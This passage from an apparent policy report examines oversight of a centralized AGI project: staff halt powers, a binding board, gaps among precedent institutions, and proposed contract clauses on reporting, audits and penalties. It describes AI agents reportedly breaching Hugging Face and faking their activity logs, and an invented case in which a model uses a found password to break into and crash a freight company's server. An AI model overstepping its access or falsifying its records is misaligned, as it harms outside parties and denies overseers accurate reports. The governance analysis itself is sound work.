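The most detailed design so far is Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The paper assumes that the US government has taken over AGI development, but does not argue that the government should do so.

Technical staff would report to the project's leaders every quarter or so, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set multiple. They would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to stop work. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute and Anthropic's at every fourfold increase. A 64-fold increase would trigger six reports under OpenAI's rule and three under Anthropic's.

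Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt to a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the halt and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, whoever ordered the halt would have to justify it to an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates risk. If the concern seemed credible, it would go to a board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume training. The president could also order a halt.

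The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would make its decisions binding. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each of four steps: starting the main training run, moving on to later training, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems or data. At each step, the technical team would present a safety case, and the project would stop there if the team could not make a convincing one.

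Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could take the dispute to a panel outside their chain of command. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal.

### Tested and untested parts

Several parts of this design already work elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses three-person panels to settle technical disagreements, and any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it. Congress has created special inspectors general for single programs, such as the 2008 bank rescue. For urgent warnings, the design borrows from CRITIC, an American intelligence system. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

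AI companies have begun to use emergency pauses too. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has expected staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls. These are useful precedents for halting work, but OpenAI made both decisions itself.

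Nobody has given an outside board a binding vote on training runs. Safety cases are also much harder to make for AI than for reactors. Reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, and they can estimate this from the failure rates of pumps and valves. No comparable method exists for a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that developers cannot yet make full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

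### Objections to the board and the pause rule

Anyone who fears losing a race with China will object to that delay. Under the design, the United States would address this concern by telling China about the pause, showing it evidence of the danger if possible, and seeking a treaty. That could work only if China believed the evidence and the two countries could check each other's compliance.

A spy or a disgruntled employee could also sabotage the project with false alarms. Even honest mistakes could cause long delays. If 500 employees each raised one false alarm a year and each alarm stopped training for an hour, the project would lose 500 hours, or about 6% of the year. Requiring senior approval for longer pauses limits the delay from each alarm but not the number of alarms. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an alternative in which staff request a pause and the audit or risk team quickly reviews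 it. This would make sabotage harder but slow the response to a real emergency.

The board's binding power also conflicts with the president's authority over the executive branch. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without good cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The National Constitution Center notes that the Court treated a Federal Reserve official differently in a companion case, but an AI board that could veto a government project would more closely resemble the FTC. A president could probably dismiss members who voted against a training run.

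The effect of a dismissal would depend on how the law defined a supermajority. If approval took four votes on a five-seat board and the president dismissed two members who had voted no, the remaining three could approve nothing until the Senate confirmed a replacement. But if the law counted only sitting members, those three could approve the run immediately. Congress should therefore base the supermajority on all seats, including vacant ones, though long vacancies could then stop the project.

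### Who holds each duty now

Hastings-Woodhouse's design covers only a state project. The table compares how the three precedents assigned the four duties with how those duties fall on a private American developer today. The payment entry for GOCO laboratories applies to nuclear accidents.

| Duty | GOCO | Warp Speed | SEMATECH | Private company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Contractor tests, federal staff check, Energy Department decides | Company tests, trial monitors and FDA check, FDA decides | SEMATECH tests equipment, nobody outside checks its methods, each member decides what to use | Developer tests, CAISI checks by agreement, developer decides |
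| Incident disclosure | Contractor reports, federal staff check, Energy Department decides what to publish | Company reports, trial monitors and FDA check, company and health officials decide what to publish | SEMATECH or a member handles the incident, nobody checks under the consortium's rules, whoever handled it decides what to publish | Developer reports, nobody routinely checks, developer decides what to publish |
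| Deployment | Contractor prepares, federal reviewers check, Energy Department decides | Company applies, FDA's advisers and staff check, FDA decides | Member sells its chips, customers check them, member decides | Developer releases, CAISI checks by agreement, developer decides |
| Payment for harm | Government pays, Energy Department examines claims, federal court decides | Government pays, health department's reviewers check claims, the same department decides | Company at fault pays, both sides' experts examine the claim, court decides | Developer pays, both sides' experts examine the claim, court decides |

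### An invented case: a break-in a week before release

Suppose an operator plans to release a new model on a Monday, and its engineers already use the model to write software. One week before the release, the model finds a password in a public file, uses it to enter a freight company's scheduling server, and crashes the server. The crash costs the company $2 million but injures nobody. A monitoring program raises an alert overnight, and an engineer reads it on Tuesday morning. In the four versions below, italics mark the points where nobody is responsible.

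The alert is itself a matter of luck. OpenAI found that monitoring software it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, but such monitors were not running on those tests. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reports, so an operator cannot simply rely on its records. Unless a contract or a federal order requires a monitor, *nobody has to make sure that one is running.*

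At a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the contractor has about two hours to classify the event and alert federal staff. If it treats the break-in as a computer security matter, the report goes through a separate channel, and it is unclear whether anyone has to tell the officials preparing the release. Occurrence reports go to the Energy Department, so nobody has to use them to warn the freight company. Either the contractor or the department can halt the model. A department official decides on the release, and nobody outside the department has to check that decision, because the independent safety board covers only nuclear facilities.

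The freight company can sue the contractor, but the nuclear indemnity does not cover a computer break-in. If officials had ordered the contractor to run the model without certain safeguards, both the contractor and the government might escape liability, and *nobody would pay.*

Under a Warp Speed contract like Pfizer's, the company must tell the sponsor about problems likely to shift the schedule by a week or more. If it finds a problem but still plans to release the model on Monday, it does not have to tell the sponsor. Moderna's terms would require a report by Thursday morning. The sponsor could refuse to accept the model but, under Pfizer's terms, could not normally order the company to stop work. The FDA would decide whether a vaccine could be released, but nobody has that role for an AI model, so the company decides.

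If Congress had also copied the vaccine makers' immunity, the freight company could not sue over an ordinary mistake. A compensation program modeled on the vaccine one would pay only for serious injury or death, so *nobody would pay for the crashed server.*

In a consortium like SEMATECH, the model belongs to one member, which ran it in a closed test environment that the consortium designed. *Nobody has to warn the other members,* who may be using the same faulty design that week. Only the member that owns the model can halt it or decide on its release, and *nobody has to check that decision.* The freight company can sue that member, which will probably blame the consortium. Unless the members have agreed who pays for faults in shared work, *nobody has clearly accepted that cost.*

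A private developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so its report could arrive more than a week after the release. The break-in probably would not count as one anyway, because it injured nobody. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, according to the law firm O’Melveny, but here *nobody has a clear duty to report.* Federal officials may already have the model if the developer volunteered it under the June executive order, but they could not block the release. The developer alone can halt the model and decide whether to release it, and *nobody has to check its decision.*

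The freight company can sue the developer, which can probably afford $2 million. A class action over the Hugging Face attack may show how such a case would go. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the plaintiffs say OpenAI broke a California law on computer access and cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

### Clauses that would close the gaps

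A sponsor could close most of these gaps with five clauses. One would set reporting deadlines:

> The operator shall tell the sponsor, the checker and any affected consortium members within two hours of learning that a model has entered an outside system without permission. It shall tell that system's owner within 24 hours and send the sponsor and the checker a written report within 72 hours. It shall publish a version of the report without dangerous technical details within 30 days.

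The freight company would hear by Wednesday morning, and the checker would have a written report by Friday, before the planned release. Arnold and Llerena point out that state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. The written report should also explain how hard the test environment was to escape, which safeguards were off, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how the operator plans to restart safely. The event itself should trigger the duty to report. If a formal risk assessment triggered it, an operator could avoid reporting by doing fewer assessments.

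This clause would take staff time, and some early reports would turn out to be wrong. Companies would object to publishing their security failures. California lets them redact trade secrets even from the reports that legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). Intelligence agencies would object to alerting outsiders about a secret project, but the FBI could warn the owner without naming the model.

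A second clause would give the checker access to evidence:

> The checker may read original logs, question staff in private and repeat any test, including tests of models used only inside the project. The operator shall run a monitor that the checker has approved and keep a copy of the logs where no model can change them.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. But these pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A contract could set a deadline and let the sponsor withhold payment if the operator obstructed the audit.

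*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends private auditors working to public rules, as in financial auditing, because the work needs specialists and long access to confidential systems. The main drawback is that each person given access adds to the risk of theft. Security officials and companies would both object to that risk. Auditors could reduce it by working only on the operator's machines. The sponsor could pay for the protected logs, in line with the public investment in security that Gekker and colleagues favor.

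The operator's fee should make hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it:

> The operator shall forfeit up to $100 million for hiding an incident. It shall not lose any fee for reporting an incident promptly, and shall keep its on-time delivery bonus if a reported incident delays the release.

Suppose an operator would earn a $20 million bonus for delivering on time but lose it by reporting the break-in, and outsiders discover one in four hidden incidents. An $80 million penalty would make the expected loss from hiding the break-in equal to the bonus, so $100 million is enough to deter it. If better audits uncovered half of all hidden incidents, any penalty above $40 million would be enough. Universities would object to a penalty larger than their annual fee, and companies would ask for higher fees to cover the risk. Letting the operator keep the bonus if it reports the break-in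 would remove much of the temptation to hide it, but the sponsor would sometimes pay the bonus for a late model. The sponsor's managers might object to weakening the incentive to finish on time.

Indemnity could depend on compliance without leaving victims unpaid:

> The government shall compensate outsiders for injury or property loss that the project causes, even if the operator was following government orders. If the operator broke the safety or reporting clauses, it shall repay the government up to an agreed limit.

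If the indemnity lapsed when the operator broke a rule, victims would suffer for a breach they could not have prevented. Under this clause, the freight company would receive its $2 million either way, and the operator would repay the agency only if the operator had broken the contract. Taxpayers would cover more accidents, and operators would pass on the cost of insuring against repayment. Budget officials would object to an open-ended promise, and the agency would need legal authority to make it. Universities would want their repayments capped at a year's fee, as their nuclear safety fines are.

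The last clause would put someone outside the sponsor between an incident and a release:

> After a reportable incident, the operator shall not release the model or resume halted work until the checker certifies that the fault is repaired. Neither party may choose or dismiss the checker. The sponsor may waive this clause only after sending its reasons to Congress.

A private checker, chosen by lot from a qualified list and paid from a protected fund, would partly avoid the problem of presidential removal. The president could still tell the sponsor to waive the clause, but Congress would know. If the inspection took ten days, the model in the invented case would miss its release date. Commanders waiting for the model would object to the delay, and so would companies with rivals close behind. White House lawyers would probably resist any limit on the president's control of a federal project.

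A contract also binds only those who sign it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad, and concludes that lasting oversight needs a statute. A sponsor could discourage withdrawal by making chips, electricity or public money conditional on compliance with these clauses, but it would have little leverage over a company that needed none of those resources.

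*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills now in Congress that would apply to such companies. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would all let the government block dangerous models. SAFE would also put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which would cover the freight company's loss. Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but a contract could apply from the day the parties signed it.
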